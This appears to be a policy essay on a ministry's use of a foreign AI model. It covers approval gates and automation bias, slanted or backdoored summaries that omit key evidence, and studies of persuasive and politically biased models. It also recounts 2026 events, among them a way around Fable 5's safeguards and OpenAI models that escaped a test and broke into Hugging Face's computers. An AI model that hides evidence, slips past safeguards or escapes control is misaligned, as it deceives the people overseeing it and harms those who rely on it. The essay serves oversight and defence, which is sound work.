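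Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of how much two checks can overlap, although one of them was software. Its automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the software alone. The second look that commanders added after the first Patriot shooting also failed, because the people involved did not understand what the machine would do next. A second approver is more useful if that person has different information or a different job, such as a depot manager who knows what has actually arrived.

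Information from outside the model helps against both deference and persuasion. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot crews a better picture of what other systems could detect. The ministry could show its officer the depot's own fuel readings, the current map of the front and the original message behind a request. It could also ask the officer to choose a depot before seeing the model's choice. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, which may have helped them resist bad advice.

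A model's own explanation is a poor substitute for independent evidence. Shereshevsky reports that participants were equally willing to approve recommendations from the AI and from human officers once they had more detailed information. This is an improvement if the AI is reliable and the details are accurate. But an untrusted model's explanation may increase an officer's trust without giving the officer any independent evidence.

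All this checking takes time, so the ministry would have to ask for fewer approvals. Suppose it used fixed rules to decide 900 of the 1,000 daily requests and sent the other 100, including all 10 harmful ones, to the officer. The officer could then spend five minutes on each request instead of 30 seconds, and one request in ten would be harmful instead of one in a hundred. Some evidence suggests that people look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

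Yan's experiment shows how this remedy can go wrong. Some participants wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, deciding for each whether the agent could always take it, could never take it, or had to ask first. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but these participants let through about 60 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40 per cent for those who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved most of the overreach. Reducing the number of requests is not enough if the approver judges the remaining ones no better. The ministry also needs to be sure that its rules sort requests correctly, because nobody looks at the 900 that the rules settle.

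The officer could instead let the agent work and watch for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each step, but interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. This suits work that someone can undo, such as drafting a delivery schedule, but is much riskier for permanent actions. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting emails from a real inbox and did not stop when told to.

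The ministry could use planted test cases to measure how good its officers are. Each week the control plane could mix 20 harmless imitations of harmful requests into an officer's work and record how many the officer refused. An officer who refuses 60 per cent of such requests on average would have less than a 2 per cent chance of refusing 17 or more of the 20, so the ministry would soon know if it had an officer of that standard. The tests would also make harmful-looking requests more common, which might keep officers alert. The Army's Patriot training now similarly includes incidents like those of 2003.

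Test cases only measure how well officers catch the kinds of harm the testers thought of. If the test cases are obvious and the real dangers are subtle, the score will also overstate how well officers do. Yu and colleagues propose, but did not test, two cheaper measures to use alongside test cases: rotating reviewers, and having someone else inspect the work of a reviewer who has approved a long run of requests.

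The ministry could take the most serious decisions away from the approving officer. Its software could block the model from ordering the release of missiles or sending secret files outside the network, no matter who approved the request. Habit and persuasion can't weaken such a rule unless someone has the power to switch it off. Anthropic's automated reviewer has some rules of this kind, but a user can get around them by leaving the automatic mode or running the command personally. At the ministry, any change to the rule should need approval from people who are not waiting for the result.

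Fixed rules can have drawbacks. After the second Patriot shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles in that war and so shot down no more friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission, and Hawley notes that, luckily, no more came. The ministry's choice is easier when an act can wait for a general to decide. Rules also prevent only harm that someone can describe in advance, so an officer would still have to notice a dangerous choice of road.

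## Advice and analysis that no gate checks

The officer who approves fuel orders has an order to judge, but when the ministry's intelligence staff ask the same model for a summary, a translation or a list of options, the model requests no action and the gate has nothing to stop. Whoever acts on that output decides partly on the basis of what the model wrote, and may have no other source for the information. This is a reason to doubt the inertness premise, which holds that such output does no serious harm because a person still has to act on it.

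### One summary with one report missing

Suppose a general must decide tonight whether to send the fuel reserve to the northern or the southern depot. The model has condensed forty reports into one page. Thirty-nine of them give no reason to think an attack is more likely in the north or the south. In report 31, a farmer describes trucks carrying bridge sections towards the northern river.

Before reading the page, the general thinks an attack is equally likely in the north and the south. Bridge sections are, say, four times as likely to appear at that river if the enemy plans to attack in the north as they are if it plans to attack in the south. Reading about them should therefore move the odds of a northern attack from even to 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, and the general sends the fuel north.

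If the page omits the sentence about report 31 but is otherwise unchanged, every remaining sentence is true. The general still thinks the odds are even, and sends the fuel south because the roads are better. The order breaks no rule, so the gate releases the fuel. The general can't allow for the missing report because nothing on the page shows that it is missing.

The omission could have come from a backdoor, a political slant, a length limit, or a habit of giving little space to reports from a single witness, and the summary would look the same in every case. A tired human analyst might have left the report out for either of the last two reasons.

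Smaller changes can have similar effects. The model might put the farmer's report in the last line, or call it "an unconfirmed claim" when "an eyewitness account" would be equally accurate. It might translate "will cross the river" as "may cross the river", or list three options and leave out a fourth, waiting until dawn. It could also reason less carefully about one region. Its summaries would then seem mediocre, and the ministry would struggle to show that anyone intended it.

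### Experiments with slanted assistants

Experiments can measure how far a slanted model changes its users' views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and hidden instructions made it favour one side.

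People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Lazily accepting the assistant's text explains only part of this, because only 11.5 per cent of participants' sentences came entirely from the assistant. Opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

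Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those the assistant agreed with thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those it disagreed with. An analyst who drafts an assessment with a foreign model is in much the same position, and is most likely to miss a slant that matches what the ministry already believes.

A biased model can shift people's decisions as well as their opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a model and submitted a final version. Hidden instructions made some of the models liberal and others conservative.

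Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These changes are substantial, given that the average participant sent about five messages.

The two slanted models argued much like the neutral one, appealing to values and authority about as often, but the three stressed different aspects of the budget, such as safety or fairness. A filter for manipulative language would therefore probably have caught little. About 54 per cent of the participants with a slanted model recognised the slant, and it seemed to influence them as much as it did the others, so warning the general that the model is biased may not do much good. Fisher and colleagues warn, however, that the sample may have been too small to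 detect a difference.

Both experiments used older models, online volunteers and subjects on which people's views may be easy to change. Neither measured whether the effects lasted. Trained officers may be harder to persuade, and the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* trusted an AI less than they trusted human colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments of 2025 suggest that newer models can be highly persuasive. But in all of these studies people could react to what the model told them, whereas the general in the example has nothing to be sceptical about because the important sentence is missing.

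### How American and Chinese models advise in a crisis

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) studied the advice directly in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They put different countries into 400 invented scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions, and asked seven models to choose among fixed responses.

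The models differed significantly only on whether to escalate a dispute. Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest of Meta's Llama models recommended force more readily than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The developer's nationality can't be the main explanation for these differences, because the small Llama model recommended force much more readily than a larger Llama from the same American company. All seven models tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

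CSIS later tested DeepSeek-V3. *Hawkish AI?* describes the result as a troubling tendency that DeepSeek shares with other Chinese models, but in its own data DeepSeek is level with Gemini and the small Llama as well as with Qwen2. An American agency that avoided Chinese models for this reason could have chosen Google's Gemini and found the same tendency.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested four American and four Chinese models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by specialists. The researchers asked every version of every question five times, shuffling the possible answers each time, and collected about 380,000 responses. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. The most and least escalatory models were both Chinese,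 and the researchers do not attribute the differences to where a model was developed.

These results contradict an earlier account by two members of the same team. In May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* stated that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were more willing than other models to advise states to acquire them. In the August paper, no model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of crisis answers, and every model advised against acquiring the weapons at least 99 per cent of the time. The commentary covered seven models and the paper eight, so the team may have changed the study in between. The August figures deserve more weight because the researchers released the responses behind them.

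The more useful finding for the ministry is how often a model contradicted itself.

| Model | Developer's country | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | United States | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | China | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | United States | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | China | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | United States | 36% | 20% |
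| GLM | China | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | China | 25% | 42% |

An officer who asks DeepSeek once whether to threaten a nuclear strike may get an answer that the model would reverse if asked again a minute later. The control plane could ask five times and show the officer all five answers. That would reveal inconsistent advice, but it would not reveal a slant that all five answers shared. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

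The average share of nuclear answers also depended on which country the model was advising. It was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sound analysis, since states have different nuclear doctrines. The study has no correct answers or human experts to compare the models with, so it can show that models disagree but not which of them gives bad advice. The models also chose from a short list, which is very different from drafting options for a general.

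### Where a model's sympathies come from

A government can influence a model without any power over its developer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official websites would not remove most of this material.

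To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained an older Llama model on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to political questions in Chinese that were, almost 80 per cent of the time, more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect.

Commercial American models show signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues asked models the same questions about China in Chinese and another language, then had nine people compare the answers without knowing which language each had come from. The nine judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries that each have a language largely their own, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models described its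 government in that language. The researchers acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, and they base their case on all the results together.

The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may matter even more. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models before and after that training. They asked the models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in incidents such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before the training, but afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Telling it to be as neutral as possible removed only about a third to a half of this preference.

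The training moved answers towards the developer's own side in six of the seven models, but with so few models, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and one Chinese company's model moved against China. Qwen favoured China as strongly on routine matters such as airspace and trade as on sensitive ones such as sovereignty. A ministry that tested Qwen only with questions about Taiwan could miss how it responds to questions about a border incident.

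The two studies are compatible. Bladon and Bent's multiple-choice test could have missed leanings that a raw model already had. Waight and colleagues gave their Llama model ordinary assistant training after training it on the Chinese articles, and the effect remained.

A model's leanings also depend on what is measured. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two standard surveys of moral and social values, and all twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Yet in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), every Chinese model failed a test on Taiwan's sovereignty, and 15 of the 17 models tested took inconsistent positions in Chinese and English. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) found that models judge an identical policy differently depending on which foreign state supports it. Claude Sonnet reacted most strongly to Chinese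 and Russian support for a security policy. A ministry could delete sponsors' names from proposals before asking a model to rank them.

Even an unbiased model can pick up a slant from the documents it reads. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, asked four older models who owns various disputed territories and let them consult state media before answering. The articles moved the models' answers towards the publishing country's claims, and English articles written for foreigners had the strongest effect. When the models could consult the media of every country with a claim, their answers varied less between languages but did not agree more with Wikipedia. The ministry's intelligence staff read foreign state media as part of their job, so this would happen in their work whichever model they used.

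### Output that trains the next model

The ministry may hope to replace the foreign model with a domestic one. Its archive of summaries would be convenient training material, but a model trained on them will also learn to leave out what they habitually leave out, much as DeepSeek's Llama-based model picked up R1's biases. At 20 summaries a day, the archive would take less than a year to reach 6,400 documents, the number that shifted Waight and colleagues' Llama model. Most summaries would be far less slanted than scripted propaganda, so the effect would probably be weaker. But the ministry might check the new model less carefully because it was domestic.

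Removing slanted passages from the archive might not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. The researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers alone, and it sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

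Cloud and colleagues found this only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights. In that case, a small training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's in other respects. When the starting points differ, there is no reason to expect that step to pass on the trait.

This condition limits the danger. If the ministry trains a domestic model from scratch, the foreign model's number sequences should not secretly pass anything on to it. The risk is greater if both models descend from the same open-weight model, which is plausible because many products are adapted from a few model families. Even then, the ministry would have an obvious reason to be suspicious, since its "domestic" model would contain the foreign developer's weights.

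Later tests reproduced the effect in a small Google model but cast doubt on how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap method of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. If that is correct, a ministry could avoid the problem by training all the weights, which costs more. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI, whose models showed the effect reliably, does not disclose how its training service works.

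Ordinary imitation is the more serious risk, because it doesn't require the models to share a starting point. The ministry can reduce it by recording which model wrote each document and training the new model only on summaries that analysts wrote themselves or corrected against the original reports. The same labels would help a later model search the archive, since it could consult the farmer's report instead of a summary that omits it.

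### Human analysts are biased too

Defenders of the gate can reply that governments have always relied on biased advice. Analysts cling to their first explanation, and allies pass on intelligence that suits their own policies. In 2003 the United States justified the invasion of Iraq partly with claims about mobile germ-weapons laboratories. German intelligence had interviewed the informant behind those claims, who later admitted making them up. Governments kept reading their allies' reports even after that.

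This is a good reply to anyone who wants a foreign model's advice to be free of bias before a government uses it. In one respect, a model's bias is even easier to manage than a person's, because the ministry can test a model in ways no analyst would put up with. It can give the model the same forty reports a thousand times overnight, swap the countries' names and count how often the model's conclusions change.

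In other respects the model is worse than a human analyst. Ten analysts with different prejudices will correct some of each other's mistakes, but if one model writes every department's summaries, the same slant appears in all of them. An analyst who left out report 31 can explain why, and a superior who has known the analyst for years can judge the explanation. If the model explains an omission, the explanation is more output from the same untrusted source. A hostile state can also direct the model's developer, and few governments hire analysts whose employer is subject to such direction.

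Anyone who makes this reply also concedes that advice can do serious harm that the gate does nothing to prevent, because otherwise the ministry would not need methods for managing biased advice.

### Checking the analysis

Intelligence agencies do have such methods. They require analysts to identify the source of each claim and state how confident they are, and they may assign a colleague to argue the opposite case. In a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists the possible explanations, compares every piece of evidence with each of them, and looks mainly for evidence that rules one out. An analyst who applied this to all forty reports would find the bridge sections hard to ignore, because they fit a southern attack badly. But the technique can only correct reasoning about evidence the analyst has seen, so an analyst who applied it to the model's one-page summary,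 which omits the bridge sections, would miss them.

The ministry should therefore apply its safeguards before the model has narrowed the evidence. It could require one line on every report instead of a one-page summary of all forty. Software can check that every report has a line, so the model could no longer omit one entirely, and the general would have only slightly more to read. The line on report 31 might still be bland ("vehicles seen near river"), so officers could also write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, such as any sign of bridging equipment, and have the model list the numbers of the reports relevant to each item.

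Checking each statement in a summary against its source doesn't reveal omissions. To catch those, an analyst could read five of the forty reports in full, chosen at random, and check whether the summary covers them. If the model has dropped one vital report, the analyst has a 12.5 per cent chance of picking it. If the model drops one every day, the analyst has about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one of them within 20 days, and will notice the omission if the report is clearly important. Random reading is therefore likely to reveal a habitual slant but unlikely to reveal a backdoor that works once.

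A second model can read all forty reports every time. Suppose each of the two models drops report 31 from 10 per cent of its summaries. If they err independently, both drop it 1 per cent of the time. But if the second model drops it in half the cases where the first one does, both drop it 5 per cent of the time, so the second model halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth.

There is good reason to expect some overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, which are the ones a ministry would want. The study did not cover summaries, but models trained on much of the same web text may well learn to treat many of the same facts as important.

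Chinese state media are part of that shared text. Messing, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper by Waight and colleagues, later found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from those media much more often than the models in that study did. If an American and a Chinese model both give a reassuring summary of Chinese-language reports, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Comparing models' answers is still worthwhile on some questions. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that Qwen and the Western models they tested would often disagree about who was to blame in a clash between China and a Western country. The ministry could then assign a human analyst to the cases where the models disagree. Choosing models from rival countries should therefore help most with slants that the developers introduced, and least with those that come from the public web.

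These checks matter most where the summary replaces an analyst's own reading, as it does for the general. The ministry may also hold thousands of intercepted messages that nobody has time to read. If the model finds ten important ones and misses five, the ministry has still gained ten, as long as its officers don't assume that the messages the model didn't flag contain nothing important.

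## Keeping the model available and unchanged

A ministry that relies on a model to pick out the important messages from thousands also has to worry about losing the model. The continuity premise is that the state can keep the model running and unchanged without the supplier. A gate does little to ensure this, because refusing an action such as a fuel order doesn't make a foreign company keep answering the ministry's requests.

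Continuity can fail through withdrawal, alteration or ageing. The supplier or its government may withdraw the model, so that requests get no answer. The supplier may alter it, perhaps without telling anyone, so that the ministry no longer has the model it tested. Even if neither happens, the model ages as the world changes and rivals get newer models. Protecting the model against alteration tends to make ageing worse, because it also prevents improvements.

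### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, particularly cyberattacks, and Anthropic offered it to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

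The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, although the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI later agreed that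 Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. Whoever was right, a ministry abroad had not caused the suspension and could not end it.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, just under three weeks after the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

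When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and blocks them. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A ministry that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have found in July that a different model was answering some of its requests. Anthropic announced the change, but customers could not keep the earlier version.

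Anthropic also promised to give the US government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. American officials will therefore often know how the next version behaves before a foreign ministry can test it.

### How Europe responded

The European Commission said on 14 June it was assessing the practical effects and that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, said Europe was not a security risk and that the episode showed why it needed to depend less on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

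French politicians called for faster support for Mistral, the leading French developer, according to the trade site New Space Economy. In January, France's armed forces ministry had already signed an agreement to use Mistral's models on national infrastructure for sensitive data. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on a few models and said Canada should build its own capacity and diversify.

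These plans will take years, and European officials have meanwhile continued to seek access to the American models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September, more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to provide it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA had received OpenAI's newest model within about a week of its release. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic would say which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency had, so outsiders can't tell whether ENISA's findings will apply to the version other organisations use.

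### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved an American supplier, but it produced the most detailed public record of what a developer can do to a model after delivering it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, more recently in a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms prohibited two military uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

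In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but it kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop the remaining restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them.

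Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove Claude.

The Pentagon's main technical argument came from a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, and Michael saw this as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

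Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replies that once Claude is running on classified systems, the company cannot access the model, see how anyone uses it, or disable or alter it, and can influence it only before deployment. The brief adds that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of refusing them in public.

Judge Rita Lin of the California court accepted this account of the technology on 27 August, finding that the government had not disputed it. Under this account, a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade by itself. Anthropic can change it only by training a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before use. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin struck down one of the two designations,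 mainly as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said that it had no "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also held that the law covers such changes even when the supplier means well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly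 enforces its terms.

The two courts disagreed about the law much more than about the technology. Lin was considering the copy of Claude that the Pentagon already had, which Anthropic could not tamper with, while the appeals judges were considering its replacement, which Anthropic would train. The government's lawyer likewise warned at a hearing in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier's power over the owner of a frozen model therefore depends on how long the owner can do without an upgrade. The Pentagon probably can't wait long, but an office that translates routine forms might be able to wait for years.

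Developers train models to refuse some work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the court found built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

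Testing a new version before installing it should reveal refusals like these, because they occur in everyday work. Testing is much less likely to reveal a refusal that a developer has trained the model to make only during a particular war. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that Anthropic did this, and the company had written its limits into the contract. A developer under a hostile government would have good reason to hide such limits.

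On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

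A foreign ministry would have less leverage than the Pentagon in such a dispute. It could not threaten to compel an American company to supply a model, and it might face both the company's restrictions and Washington's.

### Possible limits on Chinese models

China may also restrict foreign access to its models. In July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, according to the early reports that *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) relied on. Uren gave no details of how the restrictions would work.

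Beijing has had reasons to allow open releases, which help Chinese companies win users abroad and fit the government's claim to treat AI as a global public good. But anyone can quickly strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so releasing one that is skilled at attacking computers could endanger China too. For this reason, Uren suspected that the steady supply of strong open-weight models was ending.

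American sanctions could also disrupt the supply. In July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions on Chinese AI companies were possible, after another official accused Moonshot of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale. Earlier American chip sanctions disrupted Britain's plans for Huawei, although Britain was not their target. New sanctions could similarly disrupt the plans of a ministry that depends on a Chinese developer's next model.

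A developer could also change its licence, the terms under which others may use the weights. The new terms might require payment or forbid military use. A government could still run the model on a sealed computer, but if it ignored the licence it might break its own copyright law, and its contractors might refuse to take part.

Most of these measures would affect later versions. If the ministry has already downloaded a model under terms that permit its use, neither Beijing nor the developer can take the file back.

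### How downloaded weights age

Downloaded weights therefore give strong protection against withdrawal and alteration. They can also help when a hosted model is available but refuses an urgent task. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading hosted models, but their safeguards interfered because the evidence contained real attack commands. It then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

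But the weights do not improve after the download. Uren reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models overall. If the ministry downloads one that is six months behind and keeps it for two years, the model will then be roughly 30 months behind. That hardly matters for sorting letters but matters a great deal for defending a network against attackers with newer models. The model will also lack information about weapons, officials or place names that appeared after its training, unless the ministry includes it in each request.

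Security fixes are another weakness. The software that runs the model needs regular patches, and on a sealed network somebody has to carry each one in and check it. The weights can't be patched the way ordinary software can. When Anthropic learned of the way around Fable 5's safeguards, it trained a new classifier within weeks. If someone finds a new way to hijack the ministry's model, the ministry must build its own filter, retrain the model or find a newer one. Retraining would change the model, so the ministry would have to test it again.

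Claude Gov shows that a customer can sometimes get a fixed copy of a closed model too. A ministry abroad could ask an American supplier for the same arrangement in a domestic data centre. That would protect the ministry against changes by the developer, but not necessarily against another order like the one in June, because an American cloud company running the data centre would probably obey it.

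### Pinning, fallback models and rehearsal

Version pinning means staying with one tested version until the customer decides to change. If the ministry has downloaded the weights, it only has to keep the file and check its fingerprint. If the supplier hosts the model, the ministry depends on the supplier's promise to keep serving the same version, and can check this only by testing the model's answers.

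Such tests can reveal large changes quickly. Suppose the ministry gives the model 500 new questions of similar difficulty every night, and the model normally gets 90 per cent right. Chance alone will usually move the nightly score by a point or so. A fall to 85 per cent would stand out on the first night, but the ministry would need more than two weeks of results to be confident of a fall to 89 per cent. A change that affected only a few rare subjects might never show up in the scores.

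While a version is pinned, the ministry goes without improvements, and the supplier will eventually stop serving that version. The longer the ministry waits to upgrade, the more the next version is likely to differ from the one its staff know. After an upgrade, the ministry should keep the previous version for a while so that it can go back if the new one performs badly. With a hosted model, this also requires the supplier's agreement.

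A fallback model is a second model that can take over if the first becomes unavailable. It helps less if the same event could disable both.

| Event | Older model from the same supplier | Model from another supplier in the same country | Open weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government restricts one company's newest models, as in June 2026 | Available | Available | Available |
| The customer falls out with one supplier, as the Pentagon did | Probably lost | Available | Available |
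| A government restricts all its companies' best hosted models | Perhaps available | Only weaker models available | Available |
| The connection to the outside world fails | Lost | Lost | Available |

Contracts offer less protection than a fallback. New Space Economy recommends that public agencies require advance notice before a supplier retires a model, and evidence that the service can continue without it. These terms protect against a supplier's commercial decisions, but they would not have helped in June, when Anthropic itself had no warning.

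A fallback model also has to work with the ministry's systems, so the decision-sovereignty design uses one format for every model's output. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* also calls for "degraded modes", planned ways of working with a weaker model or none. It warns that a system that stops when its model is unavailable may be safe but is strategically brittle. For the ministry, a degraded mode might mean planning only urgent convoys by hand.

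The ministry can only find out whether its plan works by rehearsing it. It could switch off the main model for a day without warning the staff, then count the late deliveries and the fallback model's errors. Officers would also learn how the fallback model's mistakes differ from the main model's. If staff have forgotten how to plan a convoy by hand, it is much better to discover this in peacetime.

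Replacing the model takes a lot of work even when it goes well. Suppose the ministry uses the model for 40 kinds of task, and adapting and testing each one for a new version takes three working days. One replacement takes 120 working days of staff time. If the ministry keeps a main model and a fallback and updates each twice a year, it needs more than two people working full time on updates. It also needs computers that can run the fallback at short notice, although these could do less urgent work the rest of the time.

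The American government's removal of Claude gives some idea of how long it takes to replace a model. The Treasury made Anthropic's models unavailable within about a week, but switching off a model is much easier than replacing the work it did. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days, although it had other American suppliers to choose from. A ministry that had never rehearsed a replacement might also need six months, which it might not have during a war.

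### Protection against withdrawal comes mostly from China

Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a ministry worried about losing access to an American model has a reason to download one from a country it may trust even less. This could secure continuity but weaken the other premises, since the model would keep any slant or backdoor it came with.

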